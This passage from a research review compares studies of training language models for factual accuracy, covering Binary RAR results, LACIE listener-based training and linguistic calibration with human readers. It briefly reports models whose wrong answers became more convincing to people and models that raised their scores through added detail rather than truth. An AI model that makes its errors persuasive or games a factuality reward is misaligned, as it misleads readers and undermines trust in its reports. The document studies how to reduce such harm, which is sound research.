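Amatya and colleagues did not test Binary RAR or Sun and colleagues' reward model for pictures. But Luo and colleagues trained five models with Binary RAR to compare it with their own method. The table gives their averages over five sets of questions. "Detail" is the number of supported claims as a percentage of the number expected, capped at 100%.

| Model | Claims supported | Detail |
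|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 55.1% → 54.9% | 75.0% → 73.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.2% → 62.7% | 79.4% → 76.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.7% → 63.8% | 79.9% → 80.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 56.4% → 54.6% | 63.2% → 74.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.9% → 62.6% | 67.7% → 81.0% |

The two Llama models' overall scores rose because their answers became more detailed, not because a larger share of their claims were true. The share of unsupported claims fell by only 2.4 points for Qwen3-8B, the model in Chen, Asai and colleagues' main experiment, while the original paper reports a 24-point fall in false claims.

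The two figures are not directly comparable because the training questions, test questions and checking models differed. Binary RAR also needs a well-chosen drift penalty, and researchers have less reason to tune a rival's method than their own. Still, its large reduction in false claims has not yet appeared in an outside test.

### Are people misled less often?

None of these tests had people judge the trained models' answers. Error counts alone don't show how many people would be misled, because that also depends on how often people believe the remaining errors. In one of Wen and colleagues' reading experiments, people's acceptance of wrong answers rose from 41% to 65%. If acceptance rose that much while a factuality reward cut wrong answers by a third, people would accept slightly more wrong answers than before.

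Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, trained a model specifically to lower this acceptance rate. It wrote ten answers to each of 10,000 trivia questions. A second model, acting as a listener, decided whether to accept each one. The researchers hid the final answer from the listener and told it to ignore what it knew, so it had to judge by how confident the rest of the text sounded. They then trained the first model on pairs of answers, using this order of preference:

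1. Correct and accepted, or wrong and rejected
2. Correct but rejected
3. Wrong but accepted

Under this scheme, a confident tone helps a correct answer and hurts a wrong one. The team tested the result on five people, excluding questions they already knew the answer to. People accepted 32 of 42 wrong answers (76%) from the model before training and 17 of 41 (41%) after. They accepted about as many correct answers as before (30 compared with 31).

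This is direct evidence that training can make errors less convincing, though it comes from a small test with short trivia questions. Some of the improvement probably came from the model saying "I don't know" much more often after training. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also trained a version on correctness alone, but did not show its answers to people. On TruthfulQA, an automatic judge rated 27% of answers truthful before training, 39% after training on correctness alone, and 55% after training with the listener. The share rated informative fell from 99% to 90% with the listener.

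In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) used human readers to compare a correctness reward with a reader-based reward. For the reader-based reward, a reader sees a paragraph, then gives a probability for each possible answer to a related question. The reward is the logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. During training, a model gave these probabilities instead of a human.

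For example, the researchers asked what Hiram Percy Maxim invented for guns. The correct answer is the silencer. The model trained on correctness confidently credited him with the Maxim machine gun and said it had earned him the nickname "the father of the machine gun". The model trained on readers' forecasts gave a 50% chance to the Maxim gun, 25% to the silencer and 25% to the machine gun. A reader who adopted those probabilities would give the silencer a 25% chance, which produces a reward of ln 0.25, or −1.4. A reader who was convinced by the first model's answer and gave the silencer only a 1% chance would produce a reward of −4.6.

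Human readers' confidence matched their accuracy much better with the second model, and their answers were at least about as accurate. So a policy can earn a correctness reward and still leave readers too sure of its mistakes. However, this study's reward checked one answer per paragraph, not each claim. To find out whether claim-checking rewards reduce the harm from convincing falsehoods, researchers would have to repeat Wen and colleagues' human test on a policy before and after such training, and count how many wrong answers it gives and how many of them people accept.
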